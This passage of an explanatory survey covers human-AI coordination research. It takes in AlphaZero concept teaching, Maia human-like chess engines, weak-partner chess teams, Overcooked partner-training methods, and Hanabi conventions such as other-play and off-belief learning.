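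Most of the resulting vectors are useless or describe something already known, so the researchers applied two filters. The first tested whether another program could learn the concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's move in positions showing the concept. The researchers trained it on some of those positions, tested it on others, and compared the result with training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

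The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers rebuilt each vector from the activations in AlphaZero's games and from those in grandmasters' games, and kept it only if AlphaZero's games consistently gave a more accurate result. This removed another 27.1%. "Novel" here means that a concept is poorly represented in a sample of grandmaster games, so somebody may still have thought of it before.

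In one of the puzzles, a grandmaster put a bishop on a natural square. AlphaZero first puts it on a more advanced square, lets a pawn chase it away, and retreats it to the square the grandmaster chose. This seemingly pointless detour weakens the defenses around Black's king by drawing the pawn forward. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, 9 points of material for 6 by the usual count, and have the better position. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not advanced.

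### Teaching four grandmasters

The four grandmasters in the study were all current or former world champions. They first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, without help. Then they studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's continuations, without explanations or names for the concepts. Finally, they tried to solve new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

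| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they improved from 25% correct to 47%. They did better on 8 of the 13 concepts, the same on 3 and worse on 2, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12 for that average, which looks too small, because this mix of gains and losses implies at least 0.3. The improvement is probably still more than luck, but the evidence for it is weaker than the reported error implies.

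It is harder to tell what the grandmasters learned. Unlike the student networks, they had no comparison group that studied random AlphaZero moves, so the examples may simply have encouraged them to look for strange moves. The researchers raise this possibility but think it less likely with players who always look for unobvious ideas. They call the study a proof of concept. People solving a puzzle also know there is something to find, which they don't know in a real game. Still, some of the world's best players seem to have picked up some of AlphaZero's ideas from a handful of examples, without anyone putting those ideas into words.

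### Whether human play has improved

There is much more data on Go. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) scored 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021 by comparing the chance of winning after each move with the chance after KataGo's preferred move. The quality of play barely changed for 66 years, then rose clearly after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of other superhuman programs in 2017. Players also began to depart from known opening sequences earlier in the game.

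The data suggest that they did more than memorize the programs' moves. About 60% of the professionals' moves differed from KataGo's choice, and those moves improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, even though 99% of opening sequences are new to the historical record by move 21. Before the programs arrived, a new move was on average 0.61 points worse than a familiar one on the researchers' quality index. Their estimates imply that the gap then shrank to about 0.09, so professionals became much better at inventing moves.

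The timing alone doesn't prove that the programs were responsible, but a natural experiment that Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024) describe in *Computers and chess masters* makes it more likely. Go players serving in the Korean Army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. The University at Albany's *AI Shapes Human Decision Making in Go* describes a separate analysis of nearly 750,000 moves, which also found that professionals made better decisions when they used strategies suggested by a program. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, people's moves have also matched the machine's much more often since 2017.

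Bilalić and colleagues examined 11.6 million decisions by elite chess players and found steady improvement over four decades, with no significant effect so far from the neural-network engines of the late 2010s. Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, said in 2019 that AlphaZero's influence had made him "a very different player", but the quality of top players' moves did not jump. One likely reason chess differs from Go is that chess players had already been studying with superhuman engines for well over a decade, while Go players got their first ones suddenly.

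Even in Go, people remain far behind. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* notes that no human player has passed an Elo rating of 3,900, more than 1,200 points below AlphaGo Zero's. Taken at face value, that difference means the best human would win fewer than one game in a thousand against it.

### Maia: engines that play like people

Maia, released in 2020, is a chess engine designed to predict an ordinary player's next move, which engines designed to win do poorly. It uses behavior cloning on human games, with a network similar to AlphaZero's, and plays without search. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) describes the original Maia as nine models, trained on players at different rating levels from 1100 to 1900. Each model therefore tends to make the mistakes of players at its level, from weak club players for Maia-1100 to fairly strong ones for Maia-1900.

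Maia-2 replaced the nine models with one that takes both players' ratings as inputs. According to *Playing Dumb* (2026), it sorts ratings into 11 categories, so a user can keep the position fixed and see how the predicted move changes with skill. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3 and compared it with earlier models on 884,049 positions from fast online games. The original Maia predicted the player's move 51.6% of the time, Maia-2 52.0%, GPT-3.5 53.7%, a larger model called Allie 55.9% and Maia-3 57.1%. Maia-3 also takes the seven previous positions as input, which helps considerably because they show what the player was planning, even though they have almost no bearing on which move is best.

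A strong engine chooses the same moves as weak players less often than Maia does. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) describes games between teams of engines that included Maia-1100 and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source recreation of AlphaZero. Leela and Maia-1100 chose the same move 44% of the time. This figure isn't directly comparable with Maia's scores, because the positions were different and Maia-1100 was standing in for real people.

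No model could predict human moves with 100% accuracy, because two people with the same rating often play different moves in the same position. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) criticizes the usual accuracy score for ignoring this variety. If 60% of players choose one move and 40% another, a model that always predicts the first move gets the best possible score but never plays the second.

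Newer systems try to predict the moves of individual players. *Matilda* (2026) reports that retraining Maia on one player's games raised accuracy by 4 to 5 percentage points but required at least 5,000 games from that player, while the later Maia4All needs only about 20. Matilda starts from Maia-3's predictions and adds search and a description of the player's style. *Amadeus* (2026) also builds on Maia-3.

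Monroe and colleagues argue that playing strength and human compatibility don't have to conflict. The network design behind Maia-3 also added more than 100 Elo points to Leela, which went on to beat the leading engine, Stockfish, in several tournaments. But Maia-3 and Leela are separate networks, the first trained on people's games and the second on an engine's games against itself. The result shows that one design works for both goals, but not that a single player can achieve both at once.

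### A strong engine with a weak teammate

Hamade and colleagues tested whether a strong engine can share a side with a much weaker player. Each team had a strong "senior" and a weak "junior". The junior was Maia-1100, which imitates players at about the 20th percentile on the chess server Lichess. They used two formats:

- In *tag team*, a coin toss before each move decides whether the senior or the junior plays it, and the two can't consult.
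- In *hand and brain*, a popular variant among people, the senior names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the junior chooses a move with a piece of that type.

The opposing team was always Leela and another copy of Maia-1100, so only the seniors differed. The researchers built three seniors to compete with Leela. The "tree" agent is Maia with search added, and it looks ahead assuming everyone plays like Maia. The "expector" uses models of the other players to find the choice with the best average result. The "attuned" agent is Leela after further training on 10,000 games in which copies of Leela and Maia shared each side.

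In tag team, the expector considers all four possibilities for who will make the next two moves. Suppose one move gives an 80% chance of winning if a strong player continues but 30% if Maia does, while another gives 70% with the strong player and 60% with Maia. Leela picks the first move because it plans as if it will make every later move itself. But a coin toss decides who continues, so the first move gives an average chance of 55% and the second 65%, and the expector picks the second.

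The table gives each agent's score, counting a draw as half a win. A score of 50% is even.

| Senior | Tag team | Hand and brain | Alone against Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expector | 66.5% | 56.5% | 14.0% |
| Tree | 56.5% | 60.0% | 0.5% |
| Attuned | 55.0% | 55.0% | 12.5% (tag-team version), 4.5% (hand-and-brain version) |
| Maia-1100 | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0% |

All three agents beat Leela when each side had a weak partner, though Leela beat them easily in ordinary chess. Maia did very badly as the senior partner, so being weak was not in itself an advantage.

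In the expector's tag-team games, its own moves were slightly worse than Leela's, giving away an average of 1.37 percentage points of winning chances compared with 1.16. But the expector's junior gave away 3.37 points per move compared with 4.21 for Leela's junior, which more than made up for the expector's weaker moves.

Much of that advantage came from tricking the other side's junior. A version of the expector that only set problems for the opponents scored 62.5%, while one that only tried to help its own junior scored 57.0%. In hand and brain, the tree agent had the best score even though its choice of pieces made its own junior's moves slightly worse. The overall scores therefore measure how well an engine handles weak players on both sides and exaggerate how much it helps its partner. The 57.0% score is a better measure of helpfulness, and the version that earned it still beat Leela.

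The agents also depended on having the right model of their partner. In tag team, the tree agent designed for Maia-1100 scored only 41.5% when both juniors were Maia-1900, probably because stronger players don't fall for the same traps. Agents designed for Maia-1900 did at least slightly better than Leela when the juniors were Maia-1100. When the juniors were a weakened Stockfish, about as strong as Maia-1100 but with a very different style, the expector and the attuned agent both scored 44%. The expector did better with models of 23 individual players. Using the generic Maia closest to each player's rating, it had a median score of 53.3% and clearly won with 18 of them. All the partners were programs, and the researchers left tests with people for later work.

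### Teaching people or adapting the engine

People can learn to follow the machine to a degree, as the grandmasters and Go professionals did, but this requires expert students with time to study. Even world champions missed more than half of AlphaZero's moves after the lesson, and the concepts they saw had also been selected for being teachable. A beginner who has to take over in the middle of a game can't be expected to find a queen sacrifice that a world champion missed.

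The tag-team results suggest instead that the engine should give up some strength. When Hamade and colleagues trained a version of the attuned agent only on Leela's moves, leaving out Maia's, its score playing alone against Leela rose from 12.5% to 36.5%, but its tag-team score fell from 55% to 52%. This is a trade-off within a single network, but an engine that knows whether it has a partner might avoid it by switching between two ways of playing. Part of the expector's weakness in ordinary chess probably also comes from evaluating positions with a fifth of Leela's usual search effort.

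The expector's moves are weaker than Leela's when Leela makes every move, but stronger when Maia makes half of them, so "giving up strength" is also a slightly misleading description. The best move depends on the partner, and the information about the partner here came from Maia, which was trained on millions of human games.

For shared control, adapting the engine to the weaker player looks more promising than teaching the player, since it doesn't require them to become an expert first. Teaching still matters, though, because someone who learns from engines no longer plays like the player the partner was designed for. The tree agent's 41.5% with Maia-1900 suggests that a partner designed for a beginner could become worse than plain Leela as the beginner improves, unless someone updates its model of the player.

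## Overcooked: self-trained agents as kitchen partners for people

The weak partners in the chess experiments were all programs. Much of the evidence about working with real people comes from Overcooked, a commercial video game in which players share a kitchen and prepare orders against the clock. In 2019, Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version to test whether self-trained agents cooperate badly with people. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) counts over 700 papers that use Overcooked to study cooperation with unfamiliar partners.

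### The game and its five layouts

Two cooks move around a small grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and take it to a serving counter. Each soup earns both players 20 points, so this is a common-payoff game. At each step a player can move one square, stand still or "interact" with whatever is in front of them, for example by picking up an onion. The five layouts call for different kinds of coordination:

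- *Cramped Room* is so small that the cooks easily bump into each other.
- *Asymmetric Advantages* gives each cook a separate area. One is close to the onions and the other is close to the serving counter, so they do best by dividing the work.
- *Coordination Ring* is a narrow loop. The cooks block each other unless both go clockwise or both go counterclockwise.
- *Forced Coordination* puts the ingredients on one side of a counter and the pots on the other, so neither cook can make a soup alone.
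- *Counter Circuit* is a longer loop around a central counter. A cook can carry onions all the way around, but passing them over the counter is faster.

### Training with a model of people

Carroll and colleagues recorded pairs of people playing together and kept 12 to 17 long games per layout. They split each layout's games into two halves and used behavior cloning to build a model of human play from each half. Agents could train with the first model. The second, called the proxy human, took the person's place in tests, so an agent couldn't do well just by adapting to the model it had trained with.

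The study compared four kinds of learned agent. One trained by self-play. Another came from a population of three agents that practiced with each other while an algorithm repeatedly replaced the weakest with an altered copy of the best. The imitation agent was the first cloned model. The human-aware agent trained by reinforcement learning with that model as its partner. On most layouts, the human-aware agent had to start in self-play and switch to the model gradually, because otherwise it learned to let the model do the cooking.

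The self-trained agents scored very well with copies of themselves. With the proxy human, their scores fell so far that they struggled to match the imitation agent, and the human-aware agent did much better. The proxy plays worse than a trained agent, but that explains only part of the fall. Carroll and colleagues trained another agent directly with the proxy, and it generally scored less than two self-trained copies did together, but far more than a self-trained agent did with the proxy.

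The results with people were similar but weaker. Sixty people recruited online each played all five layouts with one type of agent. Teams with the human-aware agent scored highest on three layouts and about the same as teams with the better self-trained agent on the other two. On some layouts, these teams scored more than pairs of people had.

Carroll and colleagues think the gap narrowed because people, unlike the proxy, adapt to the agents. In Cramped Room, the self-trained agents always took the same route to the serving counter, even when someone was in the way, and people learned to keep clear. On Coordination Ring, the agents kept colliding with people until the people gave way. A team's score can therefore look respectable even though only the person is adjusting.

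The result also depends somewhat on which games count. The researchers excluded 41 games, including many in which people got in the agent's way or just watched it, apparently to see how it would react. With the uncooperative games included, the human-aware agent still beat the population-trained agent, but its lead over the self-play agent was no longer statistically significant. If these last two agents were equally good, a lead that large would appear about 6% of the time.

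Using a human model can also hurt performance. On two layouts, Carroll and colleagues tested planners, which search for the best sequence of actions instead of learning a policy. A planner that assumed a perfect partner did badly with the proxy, and one that had an exact copy of the proxy did well. But a planner that used the first cloned model could do worse than the one that assumed a perfect partner. To keep the search manageable, every player always took its most likely action, so one wrong prediction could trap both cooks in a loop until the game ended. Real people would probably break out of such loops, so this result shows the danger of rigid planning as much as that of a bad model.

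### Skill or coordination in team games

By 2019, self-trained agents had done well alongside people in two team games, Dota 2 and Capture the Flag, the latter played in a version of the shooter Quake. These successes seem to contradict the kitchen results, but Carroll and colleagues reply that they may be due to the agents' individual ability rather than coordination with people. An agent that aims better than its opponents can win fights for its team even if it ignores its teammates.

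In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) similarly accept that agents trained in a population can cooperate with people in competitive team games, but point out that the same training still does not produce reliable partners in purely cooperative games.

The reply is plausible, but Carroll and colleagues don't test it in either game. A proper test would compare two agents of equal skill, only one of which coordinates with its teammates. The Forced Coordination layout comes closer to such a test than a shooter does, because a cook who ignores their partner there delivers nothing. In some of the other layouts, a fast agent can make soup alone while the person stands idle. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) uses only kitchens where high scores require working together, including versions for three cooks.

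### Fictitious Co-Play: varied partners instead of human data

Collecting human games is slow and expensive, and Strouse and colleagues set out to do without them. They argue that self-trained agents do badly with people because they have only ever met one kind of partner. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, has two stages:

1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play, each from a different random starting point. Save three versions of each: the untrained network, one that scores about half as well as the final version, and the final version.
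2. Freeze these 96 partners and train a new agent to score as well as possible with partners drawn at random from them.

If S(π, p) is the average score of policies π and p as a team, self-play maximizes S(π, π), while Fictitious Co-Play maximizes the average of S(π, p) over all 96 partners p. The separate starting points give the partners different conventions, such as moving clockwise or counterclockwise, and the saved versions give them different levels of skill. Because the partners no longer learn, only the new agent can adapt. Its network has a memory, so it can use what a partner did earlier in the game. Carroll and colleagues' population of three lacked this variety. Its members trained with each other, which encourages shared conventions.

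The new agent did much better when its training included less skilled partners. In games with a proxy human, teams delivered an average of 10.6 soups with the full method, compared with 4.7 when the new agent had trained only with finished partners. With an untrained partner, they delivered 8.6 with the full method and 1.0 without the less skilled partners. People in these kitchens spend much of their time standing still, which skilled agents rarely do, so an agent trained only with skilled partners gets little practice with somebody who is slow. Increasing the population of self-trained agents from 4 to 32 raised average deliveries from 8.4 to 10.6, but increasing it to 128 raised them only to 10.8.

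Strouse and colleagues then recruited 114 people, who each played 20 one-minute games with a mix of agents. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered significantly more soups than teams with a self-play agent, a population-trained agent or an agent trained with a cloned human model. After every two games, participants reported which partner they preferred. They favored Fictitious Co-Play over all the others, although its lead over the agent trained with the human model was only just significant (p = 0.047).

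The agent also behaved more like a person in some ways. When there were two pots, it used them almost equally, as people did, while the other agents strongly favored one.

The human-data agent had very little to learn from, so its loss is weak evidence for doing without human data. Its cloned partner was trained on half of five games per layout, while Carroll and colleagues had about eight games per layout for theirs. The study shows that a large, varied population beats a very small sample of human play, which is useful to know when human data are scarce. It doesn't show how the two would compare with more human games.

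*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* reports further evidence for training with imperfect partners. In this 2026 experiment, 40 people played one-minute games with agents that had trained with a variety of deliberately suboptimal partners, and the agents coordinated well with them. Scores with people were still generally lower than scores between AIs, which the researchers attributed to differences in how well the participants knew the game.

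### Preferences that self-play does not produce

All 96 partners in Fictitious Co-Play learn from the game's own reward. They may be clumsy or go the wrong way around, but their training gives them no reason to cook something that earns less, as people sometimes do. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that their method may produce poor partners if the reward doesn't match how people approach the task.

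In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) built a kitchen that exposes this problem. The cooks can make soup from three onions or from three tomatoes, but the tomatoes are far away, so onion soup is the better choice. Every partner produced by Fictitious Co-Play made only onion soup. When a person started a tomato soup, the final agent put onions in the same pot and ruined it.

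Their remedy, hidden-utility self-play, gives each training partner a secret reward of its own:

hidden reward = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

Each φ records whether a certain kind of event has happened, such as picking up a tomato or delivering a soup, and each w is a random weight. A partner with a large weight on tomatoes learns to use them even when onions would score higher. The other agent in the pair still learns from the game's real reward. After many runs, the researchers keep the partners that behave most differently, add some ordinary self-trained ones, and train a final agent with all of them.

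Yu and colleagues prove that any fixed way of playing is part of an equilibrium under some hidden reward. This result is weaker than it sounds, because if the hidden reward is always zero, the partner can't gain by changing anything, so every way of playing qualifies. In practice, the events on the designer's list need to cover the things people care about.

In the onion-and-tomato kitchen, the list did cover them. With a scripted partner that only put tomatoes in the pot, the new agent's team scored 278 points, compared with 16 for Fictitious Co-Play. Yu and colleagues also recruited 60 volunteers, divided among five layouts. When people tried to score as highly as possible in that kitchen, the new agent correctly added a tomato to a partly filled tomato pot an average of 1.41 times per game, while Fictitious Co-Play never did. The new agent gave up little for this flexibility, scoring 340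 with people who preferred onions, against 344 for Fictitious Co-Play.

This training used no human games, but its careful design relied on human knowledge, because someone had to know that people might have preferences about ingredients. Such knowledge is easy to supply for a game with two vegetables and much harder to supply for a household robot.

### Comparing simulated partners with human data

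In *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared simulated partners and human data more directly and introduced a way to get more variety out of either. One neural network compresses a recorded game into 16 numbers, z, that describe how a player behaved. A second network uses z and the game so far to predict that player's next action. Choosing a new z produces a new partner, which may blend the habits of several recorded ones. To make the partners more human-like, the researchers train the second network further on human games and choose values of z close to the average for human players.

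They tested nine agents with 80 people, on Counter Circuit and a harder version with both onion and tomato soups. The table gives average scores in one-minute games for seven of the agents. "Maximum entropy" is a variant of Fictitious Co-Play that rewards the partners for behaving differently from each other.

| Partners in training | Counter Circuit | Harder version |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play population | 26 | 34 |
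| Generative model of that population | 58 | 65 |
| Maximum entropy population | 76 | 64 |
| Generative model of that population | 81 | 88 |
| Cloned human model | 54 | 85 |
| Generative model of human games | 60 | 78 |
| Generative model of maximum entropy population and human games | 91 | 93 |

The agent trained with a cloned human model scored at least twice as much as Fictitious Co-Play on both layouts, whereas Strouse and colleagues found the reverse. Population size probably explains little of this difference. Liang and colleagues used 8 self-trained agents instead of 32, but in Strouse and colleagues' tests that reduction lowered the score by only 1.5 soups out of 10.6.

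Liang and colleagues conclude that human data are highly effective, especially in the more complex kitchen. Their table also supports a more favorable view of simulated partners. On Counter Circuit, the maximum entropy population easily beat the cloned human model. On the harder version, the generative model of that population scored 88 without any human data, about the same as the cloned model's 85. Adding human games raised the generative model's score by 10 points to 91 on Counter Circuit and by 5 points to 93 on the harder version. Judging by the reported standard errors, the first gain is probably real, but the second could be chance.

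A generative model can't make up for strategies missing from the population it models. Another simulated population in the study never learned to use tomatoes. An agent trained with it scored 27 on the harder version, and training with a generative model of that population raised the score only to 35.

*Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) adds a search for the partners the agent currently handles worst. An unrestricted search might find partners that sabotage the game, so the method considers only partners the generative model can produce. The paper reports that this method performed better with real people than the others it compared.

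### Many kitchens instead of many partners

Carroll and colleagues had considered another explanation for their results. A cloned human model acts more randomly than a self-trained agent, so training with it exposes the agent to more situations. This exposure might explain the benefit, regardless of whether the model resembled people. They thought this unlikely but suggested training a single agent on arbitrary layouts, which might force self-play to find more general ways of coordinating.

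In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) trained an agent by ordinary self-play, partnered only with itself, across kitchens from a program that can generate about 10¹⁷ different ones. Training across so many kitchens favors habits that work almost anywhere, such as keeping out of the other cook's way, over habits that depend on one layout, such as "go to the third square from the left."

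In tests with 80 people on Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, this agent scored significantly higher than Fictitious Co-Play, even though it had never trained on those two layouts and Fictitious Co-Play had. It scored lower than E3T, another method without human data, which trains with a partly random partner and learns to predict what the partner will do. But participants rated the new agent the most adaptable and least frustrating, and it collided with them less often. Jha and colleagues suggest that following a person who is playing badly can lower the team's score, in which case the score alone is a poor measure of a good partner.

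But varying the kitchen during training doesn't always get rid of private conventions. Zhang and colleagues used a simpler task in which two agents have to meet at one of two goals. Agents trained by self-play with many goal positions coped well with new positions but did noticeably worse with new partners. When both were new, they scored about half as much as agents trained with varied positions and partners. In Overcooked, too, agents trained separately across many kitchens differed in habits such as which way to go around the ring.

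Zhang and colleagues therefore varied both the partners and the kitchens. They trained six partners by self-play across many kitchens, saved early, middle and late versions of each, and then trained a new agent with these partners across many kitchens. The new agent also has to predict the kitchen's next state, which it can't do well without anticipating its partner. In November 2026 they reported tests in which 73 people each played with six kinds of agent on one of the same two layouts. Teams with the new agent scored significantly higher than teams with any of the others, including agents trained with Fictitious Co-Play and Jha and colleagues' method, and participants rated the new agent as more adaptable and less frustrating.

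How much the partners differ doesn't seem to explain this success. When Zhang and colleagues measured how differently partners act in the same situation, their own population was on average the least varied of the four they compared. The kind of difference may matter more than the amount. The new agent could also partly recognize how skilled its partner was. For example, it put an onion in the nearest pot and relied on a well-trained partner to add the next one, but with a beginner it finished filling another pot so that at least one soup would cook.

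Neither Jha and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tested an agent trained on human data with their participants. Their results show that self-play can produce much better partners than it did in 2019, but not whether training on human games as well would improve them further.

### What variety cannot replace

In *Optimal Behavior Prior* (2022), Yang, Carroll and Dragan argue that training without human data won't be enough where the details of human error matter. A varied population of training partners may make many kinds of mistakes but not the ones people typically make. But in their experiments with simulated people, using a small amount of human data could also work badly. Among agents trained to cope with many layouts, those that had practiced with an ordinary model cloned from that data did even worse than self-play agents.

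Their solution is to build the human model by training a network through self-play across many kitchens, then continuing to train it on human games. People cook more like a competent agent than like a random one, so the network can learn basics such as how to use a pot from self-play, and use the scarce human data to learn how people differ from competent agents. In the simulated tests, agents trained with this model were the best partners.

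Training with varied partners also doesn't teach an agent which convention is common among people. Suppose half the partners in training go clockwise and half go counterclockwise. The agent can learn to watch its partner and follow, which on Coordination Ring takes a few extra steps out of several hundred. But if it had to commit before seeing the partner move, it would match only half the time, however many partners it had trained with. Where people favor one convention, as they do when driving, records of their behavior would improve those odds. Overcooked is a forgiving test in this respect because two cooks who collide can try again.

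## Hanabi: private signals between self-trained partners

Players in the card game Hanabi depend on signals for most of what they know. A misread signal can lose the whole game, whereas two cooks who misread each other in Overcooked lose a few seconds. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) proposed the game as a benchmark for two separate abilities: playing well in a team that trained together, and playing well with unfamiliar partners.

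### What a hint can mean

The deck has 50 cards in five colors. Each color has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The team builds one pile per color, in order from 1 to 5, and scores a point for each card, so a perfect score is 25. In the two-player game, each player holds five cards facing outward, so players can see their partner's cards but not their own.

On each turn, a player plays a card, discards a card or gives a hint. To give a hint, the player names one color or one number and points out every matching card in the partner's hand. Each hint uses one of eight shared tokens, and discarding a card restores one. The game ends after three wrongly played cards. Under the strict rules the team then scores zero, but some researchers let it keep its points.

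Hints are scarce, so players infer more from them than they state. *Generating and Adapting to Diverse Ad-Hoc Cooperation Agents in Hanabi* (2020) gives the example of a player who hears "your leftmost card is a two" when only some of the 1s are on the table. The card might belong to a pile that has no 1 yet, but most people would assume it is playable because their partner chose to mention it. This assumption is a convention that backfires if only one player follows it.

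### A code that self-play invented

In *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Foerster, Song and colleagues (2018) trained an agent that averaged 24.17 points with a copy of itself and scored a perfect 25 in 58.6% of games. Reading through its games, they found that a hint of "red" or "yellow" meant the partner should play its newest card, which it did on its next move over 80% of the time. The newest card didn't have to be red or yellow, because the hint could refer to a different card. Players usually know least about their newest card, so making it safe to play with a single hint is very efficient. All of the strongest agents the researchers studied used two colors for this message.

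The code works because each agent knows its partner's policy and can reason backward from a hint to the cards that would have prompted it:

P(card | hint) ∝ P(card) × P(hint | card).

Suppose the newest card has a 30% chance of being playable. If the partner says "red" 60% of the time when the card is playable and 5% of the time when it isn't, hearing "red" raises the chance to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.035), or about 84%. Foerster and colleagues estimate that their agents got roughly 40% of their information about the cards from conventions like this, and the rest from the literal hints and from counting cards.

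The term P(hint | card) is specific to one partner. With a partner who uses a different code, the same calculation assigns high probability to the wrong card. In their work on other-play, Hu and colleagues separately trained 12 agents with the Simplified Action Decoder, a strong self-play method. The agents averaged 23.97 points with their own copies and 2.52 with each other. One agent used a color hint to mean "discard your first card", but its partner from another run took it to mean "play your second card".

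Self-play doesn't always produce codes this private. The cross-play score rose to 17.65 when the agents also had to predict whether each of their cards was playable, which encourages them to rely on facts.

### Other-play: shuffling the colors

Other-play, which solved the lever game by scrambling the levers' labels, applies to Hanabi because the colors are interchangeable. Renaming them leaves the game unchanged, and there are 120 ways to do it. In each training game, each copy of the agent sees the colors under its own random renaming. If J is a team's average score and φ is a renaming, training maximizes the average of

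J(π₁, φ(π₂))

over all 120 renamings, where π₁ and π₂ are the two players' policies.

This stops the red-and-yellow code from earning points. When the first copy hints "red", the second sees red, yellow, green, blue or white with equal probability, so it plays its newest card 40% of the time. It plays that card just as often when the first copy hints "green", so the choice of color no longer carries any information about the newest card.

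Renaming the colors doesn't change what the numbers mean, because a 1 still has to be played before a 2. According to *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022), agents trained with other-play tend to settle on number hints as the signal to play a card. Some private codes also still work when the colors are renamed. For example, one of Hu and colleagues' agents used a hint of any color to mean "play your fifth card".

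Other-play raised the cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32. When the agents also had the prediction task, it raised the score from 17.65 to 22.07. Self-play scores stayed at about 24. The researchers then asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent. People averaged 15.75 points with the first and 9.15 with the second, including points from games that ended early. They lost all three lives in 45% of games with the other-play agent and 85% with the self-play agent.

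Other-play requires the designer to list the game's symmetries. Hu and colleagues prove that when both partners' designers use other-play, neither can do better by switching methods. Human partners don't fit this assumption, because people learn Hanabi from other people and often agree on conventions before a game.

### Off-belief learning: taking hints literally

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, removed private codes in a different way. Their agent chooses its actions as if everything its partner has done so far came from a fixed policy π₀, while everything from now on will come from the policy it is learning, π₁. The value of a history is then

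V(history) = Σ P(situation | history, π₀) × V(situation, π₁),

where the sum covers all the situations the agent might be in.

If π₀ acts at random, P(hint | card) is the same for every card that fits the hint. So when its partner hints that a card is red, the agent learns the card's color but infers nothing from the partner's choice to give that hint.

A small game shows why the past and the future need separate treatment. Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. Alice can signal with a light without losing points, end the game and gain 1 point, or give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob can see the animal. Bob gains 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one, or he can pass and gain 0.5.

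In self-play, Alice and Bob agree on a code for the light and score 10. About half of the training runs produce the opposite code, so pairs from separate runs score 10 or −10 about equally often. Under off-belief learning, Bob treats the light as random. A guess would then score 0 on average, so he passes and they score 0.5. Alice therefore expects 0.5 from using the light, 1 from ending the game, and 5 from removing the barrier (10 for Bob's correct guess, minus 5 for the removal). She removes the barrier, and they score 5 every time, even if they come from separate runs. If Alice also expected Bob's future actions to be random, she would end the game for 1 point, because he might guess wrong even with the animal in plain view.

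Hu and colleagues prove that training with a given π₀ can produce only one policy, so separate runs should in principle reach the same one. Repeating the training with the level 1 agent as π₀ produces a level 2 agent, which therefore treats hints as pointing to useful cards. Each further level adds another step of inference.

The table shows average scores in two-player Hanabi. The last column gives scores for games with a model trained by behavior cloning to play like people on an online game site. The self-play agents had a different network design, so their scores are only roughly comparable with the others.

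| Training method | With a copy | With another run | With the human model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

The level 1 agent scores almost 21 points without any conventions, so conventions seem to add only about 3 points, even when partners share them perfectly. Using a private code therefore gains an agent a few points when it plays with a copy of itself, but can lose it more than 20 when it plays with a partner it didn't train with.

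A level 1 agent assumes only that its partner will act sensibly on the facts they have. Higher-level agents assume that the partner builds conventions on top of literal hints in the same order they do. People seem to do something similar, at least up to a point. In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, Fukushima and Puphal (2026) measured how much more often players' cards succeed than the hints and visible cards alone would predict. On the conventions that people and off-belief agents both use, people did no better than level 2 agents. People also relied on conventions both earlier and later in the game than the agents did.

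Off-belief learning is designed for games in which players take turns. If two drivers choose a side of the road at the same time, there are no past actions to reinterpret, so the method is identical to self-play. A designer can get around this by having the drivers choose one after the other, with neither choice visible until both are made, but the resulting policy may depend on who goes first. Off-belief learning also doesn't capture how people adjust to each other and introduce new conventions during a game.

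### A study of which partner people prefer

*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) compared an other-play agent with SmartBot, a program that follows hand-written rules. These were the best learned and rule-based agents available for the purpose. When each played with copies of itself, the other-play agent averaged about 24 points and SmartBot about 23.

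Twenty-nine adults played three games with each agent, without knowing which was which. Nineteen rated themselves fairly experienced. The researchers expected the other-play agent to score higher and be more popular. Its scores did not differ significantly from SmartBot's (p = 0.709), although a study this small could have missed a modest difference. People clearly preferred SmartBot. They trusted it more, found it more reliable, thought it understood them better and considered it the better Hanabi player.

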